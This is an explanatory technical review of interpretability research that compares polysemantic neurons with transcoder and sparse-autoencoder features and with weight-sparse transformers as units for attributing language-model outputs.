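Many neurons have more than one meaning, so a single label such as "say a capital" can be incomplete. Neuron 1929 in ResNet50, an image classifier, activates strongly on pictures of lipstick and on pictures of wild boars. Dreyer and colleagues found it in 2024, and *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as a typical case of polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to unrelated concepts. A neuron that responds to a single concept is monosemantic. Whether two concepts are unrelated is partly a human judgement, since people can overlook a shared property that the network uses.

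### Superposition and other causes

The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) described in *Toy Models of Superposition*. As Feldhus and Kopf (2025) summarise it in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a model can represent a vast number of concepts by encoding each one as a combination of neuron activations. This works well if the concepts rarely occur together.

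Suppose two neurons represent wine, tax law and volcanoes. Wine activates only the first neuron, tax law only the second, and volcanoes activate both. If the neurons' activations are $n_1$ and $n_2$, the logits are $n_1-n_2$ for "wine", $n_2-n_1$ for "tax" and $n_1+n_2-1$ for "lava".

| Topic of the text | Activations | "wine" | "tax" | "lava" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
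| Tax law | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Volcanoes | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wine and tax law together | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With only two neurons for three concepts, the model still predicts the right token when a text covers just one of the topics. But a text about taxes on wine produces the same activations as a text about volcanoes, so the model predicts "lava". If such texts are rare, this mistake raises the average loss only slightly, and the model can handle a third concept. Both neurons are now polysemantic, because each responds to volcanoes and to one other topic.

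Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a similar pattern in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. They prompted it for the translation of the Russian word for "red", and three neurons activated on that word. One responds to various colours and the word "color", another to "red" but also to words such as "transparent" and "visible", and the third to "ted", "teddy" and "red". Red is what the three have in common, though none of them is dedicated to it. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this weak evidence of superposition, and it comes from a single prompt.

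Neurons can also be polysemantic when there are enough of them for each concept to have its own. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* points to rotation as a cause. If one concept produces the activations (1, 1) in two neurons and another produces (1, −1), each neuron responds to both concepts. The nonlinearity that gives an MLP its privileged basis discourages such mixtures but doesn't eliminate them. Gated neurons have a further cause of polysemanticity, because their activations can be positive or negative.

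The remedy depends on why the neuron responds to several concepts. Undoing a rotation takes no additional units, and a neuron whose meaning depends on the sign of its activation needs only two labels, one for each sign. Separating concepts in superposition takes more units than there are neurons.

### From a score to a meaning

A polysemantic neuron can have an accurate attribution score. On the text about volcanoes, the first neuron adds 1 to the logit of "lava". Setting the neuron to zero lowers that logit from 1 to 0 and makes "tax" the top prediction, so the score of 1 correctly measures the neuron's causal effect. But someone who sees that the neuron usually responds to wine might wrongly conclude that wine played a part in the prediction.

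This error is especially likely when a neuron's description comes from its strongest activations but its activation on the prompt is weak. For example, a neuron's activation might exceed 8 on one token in 10,000, always in text about wine, and lie between 1 and 2 on one token in 100, in text of all kinds. The label "wine" would then fit only about 1% of the tokens on which the neuron is active. In the Russian example, the neuron for "ted" and "red" was one of the less active ones, with an activation of 1.40. Its description doesn't explain why it responded to a Russian word that neither looks nor sounds like "ted".

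Averaging scores over many prompts can combine different roles into one number. If a neuron adds 3 to the correct logit on 20 prompts about programming and subtracts 0.75 on 80 prompts about law, its average score is 0, and it would drop out of a ranking even though it affects every prompt. A positive average is ambiguous too, since 0.6 could mean 0.6 on every prompt or 3 on a fifth of them and 0 on the rest. Averages over a whole domain, such as those in RACE, are more exposed to this problem than the averages Arora and colleagues use for agreement circuits, which each cover sentences built from one template, where a neuron probably has the same role every time.

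Ablating a polysemantic neuron can also damage unrelated behaviour. Setting the first neuron to zero would stop the toy model from predicting "wine", but texts about volcanoes would then activate only the second neuron, and the model would predict "tax" for them.

It is less clear how often neurons in large models respond to several concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons related to distress in Gemma 3 27B-it, whose answers often show frustration when a user keeps rejecting its solutions to impossible puzzles. They selected 41 neurons by attribution and by using a language model to check relevance, then multiplied the neurons' output vectors by −4. The average distress rating fell from 5.1 to 3.9 on a ten-point scale, and the share of conversations rated 5 or higher fell from 66% to 31%. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions,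 stayed the same to three decimal places.

Even a drastic edit can therefore leave general abilities intact. But this edit changed only 41 of about 1.3 million neurons, and two benchmarks could easily miss damage to a narrow behaviour that those neurons also support.

### Concepts without a neuron of their own

A concept can also be spread over so many neurons that none of them scores highly. If 2,000 neurons each add 0.002 to a logit, they add 4 in total. With a cutoff of 0.5% of the explained quantity, like the one for the Dallas circuit, a neuron would need a score of 0.02 to appear in the graph, so all 2,000 would be missing. Direct scores still add up correctly, so the sublayer's total would show a contribution that the list of top neurons misses.

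Common word pairs such as "social security" are a milder case. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched the first six layers of several models for neurons that distinguish each of 1,500 pairs from text with only one of its words. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher value than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, classifiers using one neuron averaged 0.891 and those using eight averaged 0.991, so the layer contains the information, but reading it well takes several neurons.

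The selected neurons were not specific to "social security" either. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked up the web text that most strongly activated the best neuron for each pair, and it almost never contained the pair. The text that most strongly activated the best features of a transcoder contained the pair in 75.6% of cases. A neuron can help to predict a concept without responding to it most strongly. Eight neurons are few enough to inspect by hand, but Shabalin and Piotrowski offer no way to interpret combinations of dozens or hundreds.

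### Writing and scoring neuron descriptions

Nobody can read the relevant text for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers have language models describe the neurons. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL by giving GPT-4 excerpts that strongly activated each neuron. As in ADAG, a description's score is the correlation between the neuron's actual activations and those that a language model predicts from the description. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 neurons (0.3%) scored at least 0.8. In 2024, Dami Choi and colleagues used the same general approach for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o mini writing the descriptions.

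A low score doesn't show that a neuron is polysemantic, because the description may be poor or the predicting model may apply it badly. Feldhus and Kopf warn that a high score may partly reflect the predicting model's skill at recognising patterns. The score also covers only the text that activates a neuron, not what the neuron writes to the residual stream.

Herbst and colleagues used similar methods to describe whole experts in mixture-of-experts models, and one of their failures shows the limits of a single description. One expert had responded to the "i" in "i.e." in 11 of 20 excerpts, so the language model described it as predicting the second half of common abbreviations. But the expert also completed words such as "Answers" and "jungle". When a second model used the description to sort new excerpts, it identified only 30% of those on which the expert was highly active, although it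 produced no false positives.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives each neuron several descriptions instead. GPT-4o first drafts broad explanations from text that strongly activates the neuron, then splits them into single conditions, such as "activates at the start of a comment". A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings, and the most central one in each group becomes a description. GPT-4o then revises each description for up to five rounds. It writes eight candidates per round, and the system keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations.

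Liu and colleagues tested the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. They found 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The revisions raised the average correlation by about 0.05 in Llama and by 0.06 to 0.10 in the other two models. In layer 20 of Llama, for example, the average rose from 0.464 to 0.516.

The comparison doesn't show how much splitting the descriptions helps, because the baseline was the same system without the final revisions and split them too. Liu and colleagues list their descriptions side by side with those from the method of Choi and colleagues, but give no scores.

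The number of concepts per neuron is also hard to interpret, because the system groups the descriptions rather than the activations. One neuron in layer 5 of Llama received three descriptions: the token "Rolla" (a city in Missouri), towns known for an institution or event, and the names of any towns or cities. These are narrower and wider versions of one concept. For another neuron in that layer, an early draft mentioned calculation, but all six final descriptions concern symbols and program code, so the system dropped what may have been the most distinct concept. The system clearly makes individual descriptions more precise, but its count of a neuron's meanings is less reliable.

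### Range and sign

Even with an accurate description of every concept a neuron responds to, someone still has to decide which one applies to a given prompt. The size of the activation sometimes helps. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that a neuron's activations for each concept roughly follow a bell curve. In an analysis of seven polysemantic neurons and 14 classes of text, most of the curves had different centres and overlapped little. If a neuron's activations centre on 2 for sport and on 6 for business, an activation of 6.3 suggests business. But the study also reports a neuron in GPT-2 whose curves overlapped completely, so the size of its activation can't be used to tell the concepts apart.

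In a gated neuron, the sign matters as well. Shabalin and Piotrowski observe that strong activations usually occur when the gate input $g$ is positive. For large $g$, Swish is close to $g$ itself, so with $u$ for the second dot product the activation is approximately

$$n \approx g\,u = (w_{\text{gate}}\cdot\hat{x})\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot\hat{x}).$$

The product is strongly positive for inputs near $w_{\text{gate}}+w_{\text{in}}$ and strongly negative for inputs near $w_{\text{gate}}-w_{\text{in}}$. These two directions are orthogonal whenever $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$ have the same length. For example, if the input vectors are (0, 1) and (1, 0), the directions are (1, 1) and (−1, 1). A neuron's positive and negative activations can therefore easily occur on unrelated text, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

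Shabalin and Piotrowski compared these units with transcoder features in a sort evaluation, a test that Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. A language model, here Claude Haiku 4.5, receives ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then assigns a new excerpt to one of the two units. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Each setting had 500 trials.

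In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the ten excerpts were those with the strongest activations. When the researchers instead sorted each unit's excerpts by activation, divided them into ten equal groups and drew one from each, neurons did noticeably worse than features. Descriptions based on the strongest activations are therefore more trustworthy when the neuron is also strongly active on the prompt.

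But the test is lenient, because the judge only has to tell two units apart. A neuron that responds to both lipstick and wild boars could still do well, since the other unit's excerpts probably contain neither. The wider sample also seems to include only tokens on which the neuron was among the most active in its layer, so it leaves out the weakest activations.

A further experiment suggests that even a neuron's strong activations cover several concepts. For each of 50 random neurons in the same layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski collected up to 4,096 of the strongest activations in a million tokens. They used k-means to sort these into 16 groups according to which other neurons were active at the same time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received excerpts from two groups of the same neuron and assigned a new excerpt to the right group 93% of the time. Some groups may still differ only in wording and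 not in concept.

When the judge instead received text that activated the four neurons most typical of each group, its accuracy was 76%. The other active neurons therefore carry information about which meaning applies. In the toy example, the second neuron's activation shows whether the first is responding to wine or volcanoes.

### Neurons in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model may need less superposition, because it has many neurons and each expert handles only some of the tokens. Herbst and colleagues tested this in six such models and six dense ones, using 58 concepts, including verbs, fractions in LaTeX and loops in program code. For each concept, they trained classifiers on the *k* neurons whose average activations differed most between tokens with and without the concept, with values of *k* from 1 to 64. If a classifier does almost as well with one neuron as with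 64, the concept is probably concentrated in that neuron.

One neuron was often nearly enough in mixture-of-experts models, while in dense models single neurons often did poorly and adding more helped considerably. Models that used a smaller fraction of their experts per token also tended to do better. For example, Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8 experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128. OLMoE-1B-7B outperformed the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing reduces polysemanticity, but don't claim that it eliminates superposition.

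The neuron selection method favours mixture-of-experts models because it uses the best layer for each concept in a dense model, but the best single expert in a mixture-of-experts model. OLMoE has 1,024 experts with about 1.05 million neurons in total, whereas OLMo-7B has 32 layers with about 350,000. The best of three times as many neurons is likely to be better even if the typical neuron is no less polysemantic.

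They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, which can make the task much easier. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive examples a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. If 95% of an expert's tokens contain the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.97. The samples were balanced before the filtering, but the filtering can unbalance them, and choosing the best expert favours cases where it does. Some of the apparent advantage may therefore come from the router rather than the neurons.

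A neuron that classifies one concept well may still respond to others. The word pairs are a stricter test of whether a neuron is specific to one concept. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, the text that most activated the best neuron in the routed experts contained the pair in 20.1% of cases, compared with almost none in the dense Gemma 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the difference may be due to Gemma 4 having many more neurons, with about 90,000 in the routed experts of each layer compared with 10,240 per layer in the dense model.

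Less polysemantic neurons in the routed experts would help attribution only for the part of the output that those experts account for. Gemma 4 also has a shared expert in each layer, which processes every token. In attribution graphs for 23 prompts, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the routed experts received less than half of the influence in most layers. They don't know whether this reflects how the model works or a problem with the attribution method. They also examined a few graphs from two Qwen models by hand and found that the neurons in the shared expert were largely polysemantic.

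## Neurons or learned features as the units of attribution

Polysemantic neurons make attribution scores hard to interpret, so many researchers score learned features instead. They train a second network to re-express the model's activations as a large set of these features, only a few of which are active at a time. They hope each feature will stand for one concept.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

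The two main networks of this kind have the same form. From an input vector $x$, they compute feature activations $z$ and then an output $\hat y$:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat y=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each feature has two vectors. The dot product of its encoder vector $e_i$ with the input determines how strongly it activates, and the feature adds its decoder vector $d_i$ to the output in proportion. Training minimises

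$$\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i .$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most features at zero. The two networks differ in the target $y$. A sparse autoencoder has to reproduce its own input, so $y=x$. A transcoder has to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it is a wider, sparser stand-in for the MLP. Newer versions often change the activation rule. TopK versions keep only the $k$ largest activations on each token, and JumpReLU versions set an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

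In the toy model where two neurons represent wine, tax law and volcanoes, an autoencoder could separate the three topics with these features:

| Feature | Activation (zero if negative) | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|
| Wine | $n_1-n_2$ | (1, 0) |
| Tax law | $n_2-n_1$ | (0, 1) |
| Volcanoes | $n_1+n_2-1$ | (1, 1) |

Text about wine produces the neuron activations (1, 0), which activate only the first feature. Text about volcanoes produces (1, 1), which activates only the third. In both cases the autoencoder reproduces the activations exactly. But the model also produces (1, 1) for text about taxes on wine, so the autoencoder can't distinguish the two topics and represents both as "volcanoes". A weak volcano signal of (0.5, 0.5) activates none of the features, so all of it becomes reconstruction error.

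### Attribution between features

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed how to run attribution through transcoders. The direct contribution of feature $i$ to the input of a later feature $j$ at the same token is

$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j).$$

The dot product depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every prompt. With $d_i=(1,2)$ and $e_j=(2,1)$, it is 4. The earlier feature then contributes 2 when its activation is 0.5 and 12 when its activation is 3. (Normalisation before the later MLP divides all such contributions by the same scale.)

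An autoencoder feature before an MLP affects one after it through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the influence changes with the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues describe a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one prompt. That result doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. With a transcoder in place of the MLP, the fixed dot products between features help answer both questions.

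Neurons in an MLP without gates share this advantage, because the query score of Yu and Ananiadou has the same form. Gated neurons lack it because they have two input vectors. But if we split each gated neuron by sign, as Shabalin and Piotrowski do, then at strong activations each half behaves roughly like a ready-made transcoder feature with a single encoder vector.

Information from earlier tokens arrives through attention heads. If a head at token $t$ gives token $s$ the attention weight $A_{ts}$, and $W_{OV}$ is the head's fixed linear map, the contribution from token $s$ to feature $j$ is

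$$A_{ts}\,\big((W_{OV}^{\top}e_j)\cdot x_s\big).$$

The vector $W_{OV}^{\top}e_j$ is the direction that the head turns into input for feature $j$. Its dot product with each decoder vector at token $s$ divides the credit among the features there. Like RelP with frozen attention, this method does not explain why the head attended to that token. To build a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues apply these formulas repeatedly, working backwards from a feature and keeping only the largest contributions at each step.

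The same idea can describe a feature without any example text. Multiplying the encoder vector of one first-layer feature in GPT-2 Small by the embedding of every token gave the highest scores to name endings such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

### The case for learned features

A dictionary can have far more features than a layer has neurons, so it has room for narrower concepts. In Gemma 3 4B, the Russian word for "red" activates three polysemantic neurons, but one of Shabalin and Piotrowski's own transcoders had features whose strongest activations were all on "red". The decoder vector of one such feature had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with a combination of four neurons' output vectors, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron, so the feature in effect merged several neurons into one unit. With Google's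 public transcoder for the same model, however, the graph contained only features that resembled the original neurons.

Merging neurons in this way may also explain why graphs of transcoder features need fewer nodes than neuron graphs to explain the same amount. Having fewer nodes makes them easier to read. Automatic descriptions of learned features also score better on standard tests than descriptions of neurons, and the sorting test with excerpts showed that learned features stay more interpretable than neurons at weaker activations.

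The choice between an autoencoder and a transcoder seems to matter less for interpretability. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### The case against learned features

Learned features approximate the model, and Arora and colleagues point out that whatever the approximation misses ends up in error terms that nobody can interpret. If an MLP adds 3 to a logit and the active features account for 2, the remaining 1 comes from the error term, a vector with no label. Neurons leave no remainder, because the MLP's output is exactly the sum of their contributions.

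The dictionary may also divide concepts in unhelpful ways. In feature splitting, a single feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a feature for cities might become separate features for European, Asian and American cities. Splitting can hide a contribution when a graph leaves out features below a cutoff. A feature that accounts for 1.2% of the output passes a cutoff of 0.5%, but if it splits into three features that account for 0.4% each, the graph omits all three.

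In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive on some inputs because a more specific feature takes over its role. A dictionary might have a feature for cities that activates on "Lyon" and "Madrid" but not on "Paris", because a dedicated Paris feature also carries the information that Paris is a city. On a prompt about Paris, the city feature gets an attribution score of zero, even if later layers use the fact that Paris is a city. Someone who relies on the feature's label would wrongly conclude that the model didn't represent Paris as a city.

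Dictionaries also have to be trained, usually one for each layer, and Arora and colleagues note that applying them throughout a model's training takes extra computation. Neurons need no dictionary, so someone who wants to follow a circuit across checkpoints can use them immediately.

On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, neuron circuits chosen with RelP were about as small as circuits of autoencoder features from MLP outputs. This removed the main practical reason to accept the drawbacks of autoencoder features, at least for one simple task.

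### Transcoder features that match a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski asked what transcoders contribute beyond the existing neurons. For each pair of a transcoder feature and a neuron, they compared the feature's encoder vector with the sum or difference of the neuron's input vectors, and the feature's decoder vector with the neuron's output vector. They call the feature a neuron feature if both cosine similarities exceed a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7. Vectors with thousands of entries don't match this closely by chance. Still, a similarity of 0.6 means that the neuron's direction accounts for only 36% of the squared length of the feature's vector.

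They examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In most of the transcoders, neuron features formed a distinct cluster. The table shows results for Google's Gemma 3 models, using transcoders with 262,144 features per layer. The first two columns are for a layer two thirds of the way up the model, with a threshold of 0.6. The last column is an average over the upper half of the layers, with a threshold of 0.7.

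| Model | Neuron features in dictionary | Share of activations, one layer | Share of activations, upper half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but account for most activations because, on average, they are active more than ten times as often as other features. Their share rises steadily with model size, from 57.9% to 82.8%, when measured at the single layer with the looser threshold. Over the whole upper half of the model, with the stricter threshold, it is around 50% and shows no clear trend. Larger Gemma models also have more neurons per layer while the dictionary stays the same size, so neuron features will tend to fill more of it.

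The dictionary for Gemma 3 27B has about 97,000 neuron features in that layer, but the layer has only 43,008 combinations of neuron and sign. Many neurons must therefore have several features of the same sign, which looks like feature splitting. Shabalin and Piotrowski report no splitting or absorption by default in the transcoders they trained, but Google trained this one.

Neuron features also behave like their neurons. In a sample of neuron-feature pairs with closely matching output directions, the neuron's activation predicted almost perfectly whether the feature was active if the input directions matched too. The median AUC was about 0.98 or higher for encoder similarities above 0.7, but only about 0.61 for similarities between 0.3 and 0.5. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features were active about a third as often as their neurons. A neuron feature is therefore roughly a neuron without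 its weaker activations, which are the hardest to interpret. Ignoring weak neuron activations could give part of the same benefit.

Neuron features make up a smaller share of attribution graph nodes in early layers than in late ones. In the first third of the layers, they never exceeded 33% of the nodes for any transcoder tested, and stricter pruning usually reduced their share further. In the last third, they made up at least 40% for every transcoder except one, where the figure was about 38%. Early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy.

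### Which features recur

A feature that reflects something in the model should reappear when one retrains the transcoder from a different random initialization. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder in the pair had a feature with similar encoder and decoder vectors.

| Features in dictionary | Recurring | Neuron features | Both |
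|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

More than 90% of neuron features recurred in both the smallest and largest dictionaries. About 9% of the other features recurred in the smallest dictionary and 1% in the largest. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only raised the number of recurring features from 9,800 to 22,000, which is close to the layer's 20,480 combinations of neuron and sign. Many of the remaining features had barely moved from their random starting directions, which suggests those directions are partly arbitrary.

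The result depends heavily on the type of transcoder. With JumpReLU and 262,000 features, about 67,000 features recurred but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least four fifths of the recurring features matched no neuron. Most active features had also moved well away from their starting directions. This exception is important because Google's Gemma transcoders also use JumpReLU. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain the other recurring features, which may well be real structure that no single neuron represents.

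Training also affects how many neuron features there are. In the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, they made up 63.8% of activations in Google's transcoder but only 19.6% in a TopK transcoder of similar size, although the second figure uses the stricter threshold. Starting the encoder vectors at neuron directions instead of random ones raised the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 from 11% to 92%. A feature can therefore resemble a neuron partly because its encoder vector started at that neuron's direction and changed little during training.

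### Matching the MLP's derivative

A transcoder may reproduce an MLP's output but compute it differently. To check for this, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared their Jacobians. The Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. For a transcoder, it is the sum of $d_i e_i^{\top}$ over the active features.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two matrices was about 0.3. It stayed at about 0.3 with only the neuron features and fell to about 0.05 with only the other features. In late layers, the MLP's own most active neurons did as well as the transcoder or better, and they required no additional training.

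The comparison somewhat favours neurons, since the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. The comparison also covers only very small changes to the input, so it doesn't show what removing a feature would do. But a similarity of 0.3 is still a problem for transcoder graphs, because their connections are based on the same encoder and decoder vectors and so may describe the transcoder's computation rather than the model's.

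A case study of addition gives causal evidence. In earlier work, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues traced two-number addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Zeroing these neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. In a public transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write to the same small set of directions. Removing the contributions of all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%.

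Of these features, 63 had decoder vectors close to a neuron's output vector, and removing only those lowered accuracy to 75.2%. Removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, but removing them together with the 63 lowered accuracy by a further 45 percentage points. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the 24 artifacts of incomplete training because removing them alone had so little effect. It seems more likely that the two groups are partly redundant, which testing each group separately would not show.

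### Replacing the MLP

A replacement test substitutes the sparse units for the original MLPs and measures the error in the MLPs' outputs or the change in the model's logits. These two measures can rank approximations differently. Suppose an MLP's output is (3, 4) and the logits depend only on the first coordinate. Approximating the output as (3, 0) gives a squared error of 64% of the output's squared length but changes no logits, while (2, 4) gives an error of only 4% but lowers a logit by 1.

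Shabalin and Piotrowski kept roughly the 30 to 130 most active neurons per token and set the rest to zero. On its own, this worked badly in Gemma 3 4B, so they trained a linear map for each layer to correct the pruned output. With the map, the model's predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original than with transcoders, but reconstruction of the MLP's output was considerably worse. The pattern was similar in other models and suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little influence on predictions.

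The comparison isn't quite fair, because the map was trained partly to keep the predictions close to the original. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't describe a similar correction for the transcoders, and the same map might also have helped them. The map also changes what each neuron writes, so the good result is due to both the neurons and the map.

An attribution graph's replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output passes through labelled units instead of error terms. On 30 prompts, with 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's transcoders scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders didn't. If the graph includes all neurons, the score is exactly 1 because there is no error left, but the graph would be unreadable.

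### Finding concepts and phrases

On 113 yes/no tasks, such as recognising sentiment or program code, a single neuron was usually a better classifier than a single transcoder feature, although transcoders ought to be best at representing specific concepts. Across nine pairings of a model with a dictionary, the average AUC was 0.84 to 0.88 for the best neuron and 0.79 to 0.85 for the best feature. The neuron was better on 70 to 87 of the tasks in each pairing and worse on 6 to 18.

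Two-word phrases such as "social security" were the exception. The table compares the results for Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, using the best single unit for each phrase.

| Model | Unit | AUC in first layer | Strongest text contains phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Neuron | 0.891 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Google's transcoder | 0.988 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neuron | 0.946 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Matryoshka transcoder | 0.992 | 21.7% |
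| Qwen 3 4B | Plain TopK transcoder | similar to Matryoshka | 2.6% |

The 75.6% figure is therefore the result for one transcoder. The plain TopK transcoder classified phrases about as well as the Matryoshka version, which is also trained so that smaller parts of its dictionary work on their own. But the TopK transcoder's features were hardly more specific than neurons, so having many features isn't enough to get one for each phrase.

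The phrase results also weaken the evidence from the 113 tasks, because the best neurons for sentiment or program code may respond most strongly to something else too. A feature could be specific to a phrase without the model using it as a unit, and neither test rules this out. Still, early layers plausibly combine neurons to represent phrases, because each layer of Gemma 3 4B has far too few neurons to have one for every common phrase.

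### Models with mostly zero weights

A third option is to train the language model so that its parts are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to few coordinates of the residual stream. The sparsity also gives these coordinates a special role that they lack in ordinary transformers, because rotating the stream would replace the zeros with nonzero numbers.

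They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark or closing a list with one bracket or two. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss while every unit outside the circuit was fixed at its average activation. They measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, the nonzero weights between the circuit's units.

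The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Part of this difference comes from measuring size by counting edges, since ten neurons that read from ten coordinates have 100 edges in an ordinary model even if most of the weights are negligible. But the circuits were also necessary, since ablating them while leaving the rest of the model intact badly impaired performance.

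Gao and colleagues could draw the entire circuit for closing strings, including every weight. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP produce two signals at the opening quotation mark, one for whether a mark is present and one for whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

In the bracket circuit, an attention head estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore expected very long lists to dilute the average, and the complete model did start to close long nested lists incorrectly. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could also make it close a flat list with two brackets. Predicting new errors is stronger evidence for an explanation than plausible labels are.

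In more complex tasks, however, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues removed some redundant parts by hand, and they caution that fixing units at their average values is a weaker test than replacing them with values from other text.

Gao and colleagues found their circuits by training an on/off switch for each unit, with a penalty on circuit size. This produced much smaller circuits than keeping the units with the highest gradient-based scores. The result is a reason for caution about attribution more generally, because even in a model designed to be interpretable, ranking units by their individual scores was a poor way to choose a small group that works together.

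The main drawback of sparse models is reduced capability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting code. Wider models improve this trade-off, but scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability is still hard. Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built for dense matrices. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

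They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations at each sublayer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change, a four-layer ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second edit had a weaker effect. With only two chosen examples in a very small model, it is too early to say whether the sparse circuit describes how the ordinary model works.

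### Choosing a unit

Neurons are the best starting point for finding which parts of an existing model affect an answer, especially in late layers. They need no extra training, leave no error term and can be ablated directly. Separating positive from negative activations and ignoring the weak ones helps. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest keeping about 64 neurons per layer on each token.

Learned features are more useful than neurons for finding out whether a layer distinguishes a narrow concept, such as a particular phrase, especially in early layers. They can also make a crowded neuron graph easier to read by combining several neurons. In late layers, researchers can first check whether a feature matches a single neuron and, if it does, test the neuron itself. If it doesn't, training a second transcoder from a different random initialization shows whether the feature recurs. Recurrence doesn't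 prove that the model uses the feature, so an intervention is still necessary.

Weight-sparse models are useful for studying how a transformer could carry out a simple algorithm from start to finish. They can suggest mechanisms to look for in larger models, but a circuit found in a weight-sparse model is not an attribution for another model's output.

For mixture-of-experts models, transcoders currently offer little advantage over neurons. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, so a transcoder with 262,144 features has only about two per neuron. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one, its features matched only 25.6% of the neurons. They advise against transcoders less than four times as wide as the original layer, which in practice rules them out for such models.
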